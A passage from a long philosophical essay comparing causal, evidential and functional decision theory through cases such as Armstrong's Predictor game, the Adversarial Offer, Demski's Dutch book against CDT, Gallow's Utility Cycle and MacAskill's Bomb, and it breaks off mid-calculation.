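
Oesterheld and Conitzer recommend caution about arguments that involve several choices over time. But they note that anyone who rejects all such arguments must still deal with the original Adversarial Offer, in which the buyer makes only one choice.

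### Following the policy one would have chosen

The buyer could avoid paying by following the policy he would have committed to on Monday if he could. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. The Opt-Out has four policies: pay, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse both offers. Refusing both is always 20 cents better than paying, so policy-CDT never recommends paying.

But this doesn't make the buyer leave. By Monday, the seller has already filled the boxes, and by CDT's calculation at least one of the two policies of buying a box is worth 50 cents or more. The buyer therefore keeps his 20 cents on Monday and loses an average of 25 cents on Tuesday. Policy-CDT avoids the sure loss but still loses money in expectation, and it makes no difference in the original Adversarial Offer.

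The buyer would do better to follow the policy he would have chosen before Sunday. If a commitment made on Saturday would influence the seller's prediction, the buyer would commit to buying neither box, because buying either one loses 25 cents on average. But it is hard to say how far back in time he should go to choose his policy.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider policy-CDT, a rule under which an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to just before the first decision in a problem. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a Predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday, the agent would have wanted to commit to one-boxing, so under policy-CDT it should take one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, the first decision would come after the examination, and the agent should take both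 boxes. A causal theorist will find it hard to accept that such a trivial decision makes this difference.

Another difficulty arises if the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. They share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. If that theory is standard CDT, she pays 20 cents to keep her husband from facing the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't see how policy-CDT should handle this case. If a policy covers only one person's choices, she can't choose what her husband will do on Tuesday, so she still has a reason to pay. If it covers both of them, the theory needs a criterion for when two people count as one agent.

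### Commitments that influence the prediction

Agents that can make commitments may behave much like followers of a logical decision theory (LDT). In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that they need not have adopted such a theory. Causal decision theory already recommends making a commitment if it causes others to predict something better for the agent. An agent that commits for this reason may still ignore LDT's advice when its commitment can't influence anyone's prediction.

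One of DiGiovanni's examples is a job interview. Nate Soares had argued that a nervous candidate should resolve to be bold, because candidates who know they will be bold have a more confident manner. DiGiovanni agrees, but says the resolution helps cause the confident manner. The resolution also limits what the candidate will do in the interview, so CDT can recommend it.

The timing of a commitment matters in the same way in the Adversarial Offer. The table assumes that the seller's prediction accounts for anything the buyer has already done.

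| When the buyer chooses | Option CDT recommends | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, if he can bind himself | Bind himself to refuse | $0 |
| Monday, if he can bind himself | Bind himself to buy a box | −$0.25 |
| Monday, if he can only pay or not | Pay | −$0.20 |
| Tuesday | Buy a box | −$0.25 |

A follower of FDT would refuse on Tuesday whether or not it had the chance to commit on Saturday, provided the seller had modelled its decision procedure.

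A commenter called interstice objected that if agents do better by committing themselves to act as LDT recommends, they are under pressure to adopt LDT. The example was counterfactual mugging, where a Predictor asks for $100 after a coin has landed tails. Before the toss, a follower of CDT would commit itself to paying, and it could make a general commitment covering similar problems it hasn't foreseen. Otherwise, it would end up with less than a follower of LDT.

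DiGiovanni replied that agents benefit from a commitment when others observe it and respond. An agent that first hears of the coin after it has landed tails can't benefit this way, and paying then just costs it $100. Both points seem right. A general commitment could protect an agent that follows CDT from many later Predictors, but not from one who made the forecast before it committed, which is the buyer's situation on Monday.

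### Betting on the difference between CDT and EDT

The Opt-Out is a specially designed example. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Abram Demski proposed a more general argument, which he revised in October 2020. He tries to construct a sure loss from any problem in which CDT and EDT assign different values to an act the agent might perform.

Consider a single round of Armstrong's game against a 95% accurate Predictor, with a player who thinks it is equally likely to say "zero" or "one". CDT values saying "zero" at 1, and EDT values it at −0.8. A bookmaker can exploit the difference in three steps:

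1. Just before the player chooses, the bookmaker offers it a ticket for 0.2. The ticket counts only if the player says "zero". The player then receives 2 if it loses the round, and pays 2 if it wins.
2. The player thinks there is a 0.5 probability that it will say "zero", and a 0.95 probability that it will lose if it does. The ticket is therefore worth 0.5 × (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2) = 0.9, so the player buys it.
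3. While the player is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 0.1. CDT now tells the player to treat both forecasts as equally likely whatever it says. If it says "zero", the ticket is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. If it says "one" or leaves, the ticket is worth nothing either. So it sells the ticket.

The player has lost 0.1 on the ticket, whatever happens in the game. In general, if CDT values an act at c and EDT values it at e, the ticket is initially worth the probability of the act times the difference between c and e. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything the player doesn't.

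Demski uses "CDT" broadly, for any theory that ranks acts by what would happen if the agent performed them. He concludes that these theories should give an act the same value as EDT does, at least if the agent might perform it, but not that everyone should follow EDT. A player that accepted this would value each word at −0.8 and leave. It would calculate as if the forecast varied with its word, but only to keep its bets consistent, and the argument doesn't explain why the forecast would vary.

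A player that foresees the third step can avoid the loss by not buying the ticket, since it knows that it will sell the ticket for half of what it paid. The buyer with the right to return a box avoids a loss in the same way.

Demski's earlier version doesn't have this problem. It again uses a ticket for the man in Damascus, which costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives, so he buys it as part of his choice of city. Once he has chosen, he accepts 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. The bookmaker makes this offer whether or not the man bought the ticket, so he can't avoid it by refusing the ticket. Together, the two deals cost him 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

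The argument also requires the agent, just before choosing, to have some credence that it will perform the act. A two-boxer who is certain of taking both boxes has such credence only for two-boxing, and CDT and EDT then agree about what two-boxing is worth. They disagree about one-boxing, but a ticket that counts only if the agent takes one box is worthless to an agent certain that it won't. Demski replies that real agents are seldom certain what they will do, and that a decision theory should also give good advice to agents who are unsure. He accepts that the bookmaker can gain less when the act is less probable.

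One of several other objections in the comments was that an agent might give an act some credence only because there is a small chance it will slip and do something it didn't intend. Such an agent sells the ticket as part of the act it intends, and the ticket is worthless if it performs that act. If it slips, it still has the ticket, so it doesn't make a sure loss. Demski agrees that this agent is safe, but thinks CDT still gives bad advice, because it ranks performing the improbable act and selling the ticket above performing that act and keeping the ticket.

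Another reader objected that buying a ticket might change what the agent does. Demski answered by making the bets so small that they would matter only if two acts were exactly tied. He also considered the reply that the agent has a good reason to sell because it learns which act it is choosing. But he thinks an agent should not buy a ticket if it knows it will want to sell at a loss whatever it learns.

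### Paying to change boxes

Schwarz's defence of CDT in the Opt-Out relies on the buyer having no stable choice on Tuesday. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* (2022) describes a problem, Utility Cycle, in which the agent has a stable choice but still loses money. An 80% accurate Predictor has forecast which of three boxes the agent will end up with. One box is empty, one contains $100, and one contains a bill for $100, which the agent must pay.

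| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

If the forecast is wrong, the other two boxes are equally likely to be the one predicted. Let a, b and c be the agent's credences that it will end up with A, B and C. Its credence that the Predictor forecast B is then 0.8b + 0.1a + 0.1c, which equals 0.1 + 0.7b because the three credences add up to 1. The same applies to the other boxes. CDT's values, in dollars, are therefore

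U(A) = 70(c − b), U(B) = 70(a − c), U(C) = 70(b − a).

The agent tells an assistant to take box A. The assistant then offers to take B instead for $60, and rules out C. Since c is now 0 and b is 1 − a, keeping A is worth 70a − 70 and paying for B is worth 70a − 60. Paying is $10 better whatever the agent believes it will do, so it switches. It would likewise pay to switch to C if it had first chosen B, or to A if it had first chosen C, and knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help.

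After switching, the agent has an 80% chance of getting an empty box, a 10% chance of gaining $100 and a 10% chance of losing $100. The box is worth nothing on average, so the agent loses the $60 fee. The agent could have avoided the fee by asking for the same box at the start.

Deliberation doesn't help the agent either. Under CDT, B has the higher value whether the agent is sure of keeping A or sure of switching to B. Switching is therefore ratifiable, and Gallow argues that even revised versions of CDT, including his own, require it.

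He also shows that an agent that follows CDT would pay to be asked about the boxes in a different order. Suppose someone first offers it A and, if it refuses, a choice between B and C. It knows it would choose C over B, so it compares A with C and takes A. If the first offer is B, followed by a choice between A and C, it knows it would choose A over C, so it compares B with A and takes B. Since it values B at $70 more than A, it would pay $60 for the second order.

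Causal theorists usually explain a two-boxer's lower earnings by saying that one-boxers had better opportunities. Gallow thinks this explanation fails here, because someone who refused to switch would do better in the same environment. He instead compares the agent to a society that ruins a shared resource even though each member acts rationally. An agent that can't bind its later choices may likewise lose predictably through a series of rational acts.

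Schwarz rejects the comparison because people who care only about the total good of their community don't produce such tragedies, and at both stages the agent cares only about its total payoff. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. If the Predictor foresees that a follower of CDT will switch from A to B, then A contains the bill for $100 and B is empty, so paying $60 to switch saves $40. A follower of EDT who keeps A finds it empty and breaks even.

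This explains why switching makes sense once the agent has taken A. But Schwarz acknowledges that followers of CDT didn't have worse options at the first stage, when they could have taken B for free.

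## Whether a past prediction can depend on a present choice

A player that follows FDT leaves Armstrong's game because it believes that if it had said the other word, the Predictor would probably have forecast that word. Causal theorists think this is false, because the player can't change a forecast that has already been made. Followers of EDT don't have to take a side, because they only need the word to be evidence about the forecast. The claim therefore matters most to a player that wants to leave but doesn't accept that every correlation should guide its choice.

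### Twins that cannot act differently

The twins in FDT's prisoner's dilemma only reason alike, and the case for non-causal dependence is stronger if one twin is an exact copy of the other. Suppose a deterministic program cares only about its own money. Someone copies it perfectly, puts the copy light years away, and gives both programs identical inputs that simulate a room with a whiteboard and two buttons. One button sends $1,000,000 to the other program. The other button gives $1,000 to the program that presses it.

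Both programs will press the same button and write the same words on their whiteboards. If one of them wants a certain sentence to appear on the distant whiteboard, it only has to write that sentence on its own board. It couldn't make the two boards differ even for a prize of $10 million, because its copy would make the same attempt. The philosopher John Leslie described a similar case in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw* (1991). If someone with a perfect clone kills a bird with a stone, they ensure that the clone kills one too, although no signal passes between them. Leslie called this "quasi-causation".

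Under orthodox CDT, the program should take the $1,000. If the program is 99% sure that its copy will take the $1,000, the expected value of sending the million is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and the expected value of taking the $1,000 is $11,000. But a program that sends the million will certainly receive a million, because its copy sends one too. The $10,000 figure gives 99% weight to an impossible outcome, in which the program sends the million and its copy takes the $1,000.

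The example is a good argument against ignoring the match between the programs, but a weaker one for non-causal dependence. EDT also recommends sending the million, based only on the certainty that the copy will do the same. A sceptic could compare the programs to two clocks set to the same time. Defenders of FDT can answer that an outsider could move one clock's hands without moving the other's, whereas a program can act only by running its code, which is also the copy's code.

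Some defenders hold that neither program controls the other, and that the algorithm both are running controls them both. Two people playing a simple game may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer without either controlling the other. If they also had to draw a picture, their drawings would differ, because a drawing depends on many personal details they don't share. Likewise, a Predictor may know that someone will take one box without being able to foresee what they would draw.

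On this view, the forecast in Armstrong's game depends only on the part of the player's reasoning that the Predictor has reproduced. This condition is hard to meet for a player that has decided to play, because no calculation makes "zero" or "one" the right answer. The Predictor would have to reproduce whatever quirks lead the player to choose one word over the other.

### Holding the past or the laws fixed

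If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature together allow only one act. An agent that considers acting otherwise must then suppose a different past or different laws. A causal theorist may find it absurd for the past to depend on a present choice, and many follow David Lewis, who kept the past the same until shortly before the act and supposed that a small violation of the laws then made the agent act differently.

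Arif Ahmed devised a bet that makes this approach costly. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a version in which the agent is certain that determinism is true and may raise its arm or keep it down. The payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together made it inevitable that the agent would keep its arm down.

| | Arm down was inevitable | Arm down was not inevitable |
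|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

The agent can't causally affect which column is true, and raising the arm is $9 better in both, so Lewis's form of CDT recommends raising it. But the agent knows that it will lose $1 if it raises its arm, because keeping it down was then not inevitable, and that it will gain $1 if it keeps its arm down. The past plays the same role here as an infallible Predictor, although no one has predicted anything.

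A causal theorist could instead keep the laws fixed and let the past vary, which gives the better answer here. In *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022), the philosopher Adam Elga argued that no such choice will satisfy a two-boxer in every case. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, explains his argument and replies to it. The agent is confident of a deterministic theory T, and faces two problems in which it can raise its hand or keep it down:

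- In the first, raising the hand wins a prize if T is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if T is false.
- In the second, let H be the claim that the world began in a state from which, according to T, the agent will raise its hand. The agent receives a large sum if H is true, whatever it does, and a small extra sum if it keeps its hand down.

The agent should apparently raise its hand in the first problem, because T is probably true. The second problem is a version of Newcomb's problem, so a two-boxer should keep its hand down.

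Elga proved that no single way of supposing an act supports both answers. If T is true, the agent raises its hand exactly when H is true. Suppose the agent raises its hand, and let a be the probability that T and H are both true and b the probability that H is true and T is false. Now suppose it keeps its hand down, and let c be the probability that H is true and T is false and d the probability that both are false. Elga assumes all four probabilities are positive.

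The first answer requires a > c + d, since raising the hand must be more likely to win the prize than keeping it down. The second answer must hold however small the extra sum is, so H can't be more likely if the agent raises its hand than if it doesn't. This requires a + b ≤ c. Together, these conditions give

a > c + d > c ≥ a + b > a,

which is impossible.

Fusco replies that the proof requires the agent to use the same credences in both problems. A follower of CDT who deliberates in small steps can start from the same credences and end with different ones. Her example is someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, who is 75% sure of staying there and trusts a Predictor completely. In one problem, the Predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast staying, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast going there. At first, the expected value of staying is $7.50 and that of going is $3.75, so the agent grows more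 confident of staying. In the other problem, the Predictor put $20 in the agent's bank account if she forecast staying, and there is $5 in Secaucus whatever she forecast. Going is $5 better whatever the agent's credences, so the agent grows more confident of going.

In the same way, Elga's agent can become more confident of H in the first problem and less confident in the second. If it faces both problems at once, it has one choice with combined payoffs. Fusco points out that keeping the hand down then dominates only if the small extra sum is larger than the prize.

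Her reply answers Elga's proof but doesn't help with the bet on the past. In that bet, raising the arm is $9 better whatever the agent's credences are, so deliberation can't change CDT's advice. A causal theorist must accept a sure loss or change the theory.

Kment thinks an agent should instead keep fixed every fact that its decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and assess each act on the assumption that the act is possible given those facts. He shows that this amounts to using EDT's value on the assumption that those facts determine whether the agent performs the act, and CDT's value on the assumption that they don't. The act's overall value is the average of the two, weighted by the agent's credence, given that the act is possible, in each assumption. An agent certain of determinism therefore keeps its arm down in the bet on the past and takes one box in Newcomb's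 problem, while an agent certain that nothing determines its choice takes both boxes.

Kment's theory can recommend leaving Armstrong's game, but not reliably. Suppose the Predictor is 95% accurate and the player has a credence of 0.9 that its act is determined. It thinks that "zero", "one" and leaving are then equally likely. If it assumes that "zero" is possible, it must rule out the determined cases in which it does something else, so its credence in determinism falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If it also thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, saying "zero" is worth

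0.75 × (−0.8) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.35.

The same is true of "one", so the player leaves. But suppose it becomes almost sure of leaving, and thinks there is only a 2% chance that it is determined to say "zero", and a 2% chance that it is determined to say "one". Its credence in determinism, given that "zero" is possible, is then 0.02/(0.02 + 0.1), or about 0.17, and either word is worth about 0.70, so it now has a reason to play. Only a player that is certain of determinism avoids this reversal. Kment leaves problems like the Frustrater case for future work. But when his theory recommends leaving, the player doesn't have to suppose that the past would have been different.

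### Supposing that a computation had another result

FDT requires a more unusual supposition, that the player's actual procedure had a different output for the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say exactly what would follow from it. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, suggests a definition on their behalf. One statement subjunctively depends on another in any of these cases:

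- Both describe physical events, and the event in the second statement causes the event in the first.
- The second gives the output of the agent's decision function, and the first follows from it logically.
- The second gives that output, and the first describes the agent's resulting act.

The difficulty comes from logical consequence. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If the procedure in fact outputs "leave", supposing that it outputs "zero" implies that the player loses 1, but also that the player wins 3 and that the player wins a million. Barnett concludes that one could use this definition to make FDT recommend any act.

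Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar objection by comparing FDT's suppositions with those in proofs by contradiction. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime will accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work like this, an agent in Newcomb's problem must accept that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

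Schwarz also doubts that the agent's credences would still obey the laws of probability. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while it makes the supposition. Some of those axioms imply that the supposition is false, so the agent would be certain of the axioms but not of what they imply.

His third worry is about what stays fixed when a player imagines that its procedure outputs "zero" in Armstrong's game. If the procedure's actual outputs in other problems don't stay fixed, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of acting differently in another.

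In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents can avoid these difficulties because the phrase "the player's procedure" can work like "the mayor". We can suppose that the mayor is taller by imagining someone else in office, without imagining that the present mayor has grown. Similarly, we can suppose, without supposing anything impossible, that the player had a different procedure, one that outputs "zero". Kocurek adds that people rarely know which procedure they use, so they have little reason to make any other supposition.

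The difficulty remains for an agent that is certain which procedure it uses, as an artificial agent with access to its source code might be. Kocurek reviews several theories that could help such an agent. Some rank impossible worlds by their similarity to the actual one, and others add nodes for necessary truths to causal graphs. In his own approach, supposing something impossible means reinterpreting the words that describe it. The agent's credences can still obey the laws of probability even if it is imagining that "not" and "and" mean something else, because we can describe those credences using the words' ordinary senses. He admits that the theory is incomplete, partly because so many reinterpretations are possible.

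Barnett also prefers to suppose that the agent had a different procedure. But the dependence is then ordinary causation, because a Predictor who examined a different procedure would have found something different. Barnett accepts this, and thinks the relevant influence comes from having been the kind of agent that performs the act. A player could then leave without believing in non-causal dependence. A causal theorist will object that the player can't now choose what kind of agent it was when the Predictor examined it.

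### When two processes compute the same function

FDT also assumes that the Predictor's model and the player compute the same function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill denied that there is always a fact about whether they do. He imagined a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign on positive results and leaves it off negative ones, so it displays −4 for 2 + 2. If its users understand the sign as we do, the calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function as our calculators. The physical process is the same in both cases, so MacAskill thought that the function it computes depends on how people interpret it.

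Defenders of FDT answer that both calculators work out 2 + 2. If the sum were 5, ours would display 5 and the foreign one −5, so both displays depend on the same sum however people read the sign. This answer would also cover a Predictor whose machine always printed the word the player was not going to say, since the Predictor could reverse the output. But the answer relies on supposing that 2 + 2 is 5, which is the kind of supposition in dispute. One could also say that our calculator works out −4 and drops the sign.

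Critics also question whether a function can determine what a physical system does. An engineer may start with a function and build a machine to compute it, but no one built people this way. A person's brain does what it does for physical reasons, and on this view, we choose a function afterwards to describe its behaviour.

### Bombs, blackmail and an unhappy father

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A Predictor, who died long ago, ran a simulation of the agent. She put the bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one, and put nothing there if it took the left. She made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She also wrote a note explaining that she had predicted the agent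 would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't affect its reputation or any later prediction.

FDT recommends taking the left box. If the agent's procedure outputs "left", the Predictor has almost certainly foreseen this and put no bomb in the box, so the agent saves $100. The chance of dying is 1 in 10²⁴, so paying the $100 would be better only if the agent counted its death as a loss of more than $10²⁶. But the agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill thought it obvious that the agent should pay.

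Schwarz has the same reaction to a case of blackmail. Paying $1 once would save someone from ruin, but FDT recommends refusing because people who would refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz replies that this victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He also thinks FDT misdescribes what would happen if you took only a box you can see is empty. Ordinarily, we would say that you would get an empty box. He allows that "you would get a million" may have a true reading if the Predictor is very reliable, but he thinks the ordinary reading is still available.

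In another of Schwarz's examples, Procreation, an agent is deciding whether to have a child, and having one would make the agent miserable. The agent has reason to believe that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the agent would probably not exist. It would rather exist in misery than not exist, so FDT recommends having the child. Followers of CDT in the same position remain childless and have much better lives. FDT's advice makes the agent worse off because of a supposed connection between that advice and the choice its father made long ago.

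In a comment on Schwarz's post, artifax argued that an agent facing an infallible Predictor could never be in most of these situations. For example, a victim who would refuse to pay would never receive the threat. If the Predictor is fallible, artifax added, such situations are possible but rare, and FDT's followers do better on average. Schwarz replied that he meant the fallible versions. He thinks a better test is how well a theory does across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He says selfish followers of CDT generally do better by that test, though he doesn't claim he can prove it is the right one.

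Another defender, dxu, argued that the person facing the threat might exist only in the blackmailer's reasoning about what the victim would do. On this view, someone who refuses is probably not the real victim. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Some defenders divide cases like Bomb according to whether the Predictor reasoned correctly. If she did, the rules imply that an agent who takes the left box would have found it empty. Seeing a bomb there and taking the box anyway is then as impossible as defecting while an exact copy cooperates. If she made a mistake, the agent should take the right box. Because the first case is far more probable, they let it determine the choice.

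An opponent can reply that the agent has seen the bomb, so if it takes the left box, it knows the Predictor made a mistake. The defender answers that the agent's choice doesn't affect whether the Predictor made a mistake. They disagree about whether the agent should hold fixed the bomb it can see or the Predictor's reliability. This problem doesn't arise in Armstrong's game, because the player chooses without having seen the forecast.

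### Predictors that use rough cues

The advice to leave is more doubtful if the Predictor hasn't modelled the player. MacAskill pointed out that a Predictor may not run anything like the player's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, she could predict from nationality alone. She could also paint the transparent box a player's favourite colour, knowing that the player will then find the box hard to leave behind. Methods like these may be good enough for Newcomb's problem, where she only has to do slightly better than chance.

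A cue that the player knows about is no reason to leave Armstrong's game. Suppose the Predictor forecasts "zero" for everyone from a certain town because 95% of them say it. A player from that town who knows the Predictor's method can say "one" and win 3, and all three theories recommend this. The theories disagree only when the player can't tell what the cue indicates. As with the childhood record, EDT then recommends leaving if the player's word is strong enough evidence of the cue, and FDT recommends playing.

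The Predictor could also use the player's record. Suppose she has watched the player face Newcomb's problem 100 times and predicts the choice they made more often. If the procedure the player uses now also produced those earlier choices, it influenced the prediction through ordinary causes, so FDT recommends one-boxing. A player who knows that the Predictor will keep using this method can do even better by one-boxing just over half the time, for an average of nearly $1,000,500 per game.

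MacAskill also objected that FDT's advice changes abruptly between similar cases. Suppose a brain trait makes people more likely to take one box and also causes, by some physical process, the money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats the trait like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose someone instead examines the trait, predicts one-boxing from it, and puts the money in the box. MacAskill expected FDT's followers to recommend one-boxing here, and he found it arbitrary that a person's involvement matters so much.

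A defender of FDT can say that it recommends two-boxing in both cases, because someone who reads a trait isn't computing the agent's procedure. But a Predictor might start with one trait, add thousands of facts about how the agent thinks, and end up with something close to a simulation, so FDT's advice still has to change at some stage in between.

We can't tell from the Predictor's accuracy which stage she has reached. She could be right 95% of the time by modelling the player's procedure or by relying entirely on a hidden cue, and FDT recommends leaving only if she models the procedure.

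A player that doesn't know which method the Predictor uses can assign each method a probability, as Armstrong's ACDT agent does with its two graphs, and leave if it seems likely enough that the Predictor models the player. This doesn't help if the player knows exactly how the Predictor works but there is no fact about whether the Predictor's method computes the player's procedure. The player then can't use probabilities to decide whether to draw the arrow to the forecast, and FDT recommends neither leaving nor playing.

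## What an agent must represent in order to leave

To leave Armstrong's game, a player needs some information about how often its choices match the forecasts, but it doesn't have to decide whether the Predictor's method computes the player's procedure. Compare two versions of a single round in which the player is equally likely to say "zero" or "one", and the Predictor is equally likely to forecast either word. The Predictor's accuracy q is 0.5 in the first version, where she only guesses, and 0.95 in the second.

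| Player says | Predictor forecasts | Payoff | Probability if q = 0.5 | Probability if q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "zero" | "zero" | −1 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| "zero" | "one" | +3 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| "one" | "zero" | +3 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| "one" | "one" | −1 | 0.25 | 0.475 |

A round is worth 1 on average against the guesser and −0.8 against the accurate Predictor, so the player should play against the guesser and leave the game against the Predictor. But each forecast has a probability of 1/2 in both games. A player that considers only the payoffs and these probabilities has the same information in both games, so it will either play both or leave both.

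This argument doesn't assume that the player maximises expected utility. A player that gives less weight to uncertain gains, or prepares for the worst forecast, will still reach the same decision in both versions if it starts from the same probabilities and payoffs. To leave only the losing game, other than by luck, it needs information about the correlation between its word and the forecast.

The player's credences about the forecast may seldom be exactly 1/2, but any imbalance strengthens CDT's advice to play, because one of the words then looks like a better bet.

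The player doesn't have to represent the correlation explicitly, because a learner that averages its rewards has the same information in another form. Each payoff is either 3 or −1, so an average payoff of a implies a match rate of (3 − a)/4.

### Believing in a correlation and using it

An agent may believe that its choices match the forecasts without using this belief to evaluate its current choice. It may also use the belief this way without interpreting the match as dependence.

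A follower of orthodox CDT believes that the predictor is accurate but doesn't use this belief to evaluate its present act. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that the buyer in the Adversarial Offer believes the seller is accurate. He ignores this belief only while he is choosing a box.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Isaac Levi argues that credences about which option one will choose are of no use in deliberation. Wolfgang Spohn argues for the same conclusion slightly differently. Levi thinks a deliberating agent should not have fair betting rates on its own options that also express how likely it thinks it is to choose each one, but he doesn't claim that such credences are contradictory.

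A player could accept this and still leave. EDT requires a credence about the forecast on the supposition that the player says "zero", and another on the supposition that it says "one". If we treat these conditional credences as basic, the player can have both without any opinion about which word it will say.

Levi's view causes more difficulty for orthodox CDT. Let z and o be the player's credences that it will say "zero" and "one", and suppose the Predictor picks a word at random for anyone who is going to leave. If her accuracy is 0.95, the player's credence that the forecast is "zero" must be

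p = 0.95z + 0.05o + 0.5(1 − z − o) = 0.5 + 0.45(z − o).

CDT's formula requires a value for p, and any exact value commits the player to an exact difference between z and o. A player without credences about its own choice can say only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.95.

With this range, a player that follows the maximin rule leaves. If the Predictor only guesses, p is 0.5 whatever the player will do, so each word is worth 1 and the player stays. Levi's view could therefore give a cautious player a reason to use this range of credences, which otherwise seems arbitrary.

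### What each rule uses

The table compares the rules in the two versions of the game, assuming that the accurate Predictor models the player's procedure and can foresee how any indecision will end. The player starts with a credence of 1/2 in each forecast, except under maximin, where it considers a range. The learner plays many rounds, while the other players play only one.

| Rule | Believes in the correlation | Uses it to evaluate the present act | Interprets it as dependence | q = 0.95 | q = 0.5 |
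|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox CDT | Yes | No | No | Plays | Plays |
| Deliberational CDT | Yes | Only to revise its credence about the forecast | No | No stable choice | Plays |
| CDT deciding in advance | Yes | No, only to predict a later act | No | Pays to stay out | Enters and plays |
| EDT | Yes | Yes | No | Leaves | Plays |
| FDT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leaves | Plays |
| Reward-averaging learner | Only as an average payoff | Yes | No | Leaves after some losses | Usually plays |
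| Maximin, range based on q | Yes | Yes, to set the range | No | Leaves | Plays |
| Maximin, range from 0 to 1 | Not needed | No | No | Leaves | Leaves |
| Risk-averse CDT, with r(p) = p³ | Yes | No | No | Leaves | Leaves |

EDT agents, reward-averaging learners and cautious players who base their range on q all leave the losing game and play the winning one. None of them has to believe that the forecast depends on their choice. An agent can therefore distinguish the two games without representing non-causal dependence, as long as it uses the correlation to evaluate its present options.

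Risk-averse CDT also recommends leaving. In Buchak's theory with r(p) = p³, a word with an even chance of winning is worth −1 + 4 × 0.125 = −0.5. The player therefore leaves the accurate Predictor, but it also leaves the guesser and gives up a game with an expected value of 1. Changing the player's attitude to risk can't make it leave only the losing game.

A CDT agent that decides in advance does distinguish the two games, and would pay any price below 0.8 to avoid the losing one. It can use the correlation then because an agent should treat its future acts like the acts of another agent, as Schwarz explains in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

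Deliberational CDT comes closer to using the correlation in the right place, because the player revises its credence about the forecast as it deliberates. But the player then uses this one credence to evaluate all its options. When it is undecided between the words, the credence is 1/2, as it would be against a guesser. To recommend leaving, the theory would need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states.

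### Whether the fault is in the model or the rule

When Armstrong published the game, he said that a CDT player can never learn that the Predictor is good at predicting it. Some readers replied that this was a fault in the player's model of the world, not in CDT. They argued that a decision theory only turns a model into a choice, so it isn't to blame when an agent fails to learn from its losses. Others thought the player had a good model and then discarded part of it to choose. They pointed out that CDT would work better with a false model in which the player's word causes the forecast.

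Suppose a player faces a hundred separate rounds with an accurate Predictor and correctly expects to lose about 95 of them. It still plays every round, because it thinks the two forecasts are equally likely and values each word at 1. A second player lacks the first player's information. It wrongly believes that the Predictor is guessing, and expects to lose about 50 rounds. Unlike the first player, it has a bad model, and EDT and FDT would also advise it to play until it learned more.

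Some critics of CDT would deny that the first player is possible. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* claims that a CDT agent can't believe in a reliable Predictor of its own choices. In its example, a Predictor makes a forecast before the agent chooses, runs the identical forecast again afterwards, and then looks at the choice. A CDT agent supposedly can't model all three results as the same, however often it sees them agree.

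This is true of the calculation the agent uses to choose, but not of everything it believes. When it considers saying "zero", CDT requires it to suppose that the Predictor will see "zero" when she looks, while both forecasts still have an even chance of being "one". Before and after this calculation, the agent can be 95% confident that all three results will agree. The example still shows that the problem doesn't depend on the forecast being in the past. CDT would give the same advice if the Predictor made her only forecast after the player had spoken, as long as she didn't base it on what the player said.

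The player's bets also indicate that it believes in the correlation. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski's agent changes its odds as soon as it has acted, before observing anything new. A player that says "zero" would raise its credence that the forecast was "zero" from 0.5 to 0.95. If it modeled the word and the forecast as unrelated, knowing which word it had said would not change this credence.

Readers who blamed the model also argued that any sensible CDT agent would come to suspect the Predictor of cheating. If the player thought its word secretly influenced the forecast, CDT would recommend leaving. But the losses don't distinguish a cheat from an honest Predictor who is equally accurate. Suppose the player initially gives a probability of 10% to accurate prediction without influence and 1% to secret influence that produces the same match rate. The remaining 89% goes to guessing. A long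 series of losses rules out guessing but leaves the other two possibilities in the ratio of ten to one. The player's credence in cheating is then 1/11, and a word is worth

(10/11) × 1 + (1/11) × (−0.8) ≈ 0.84,

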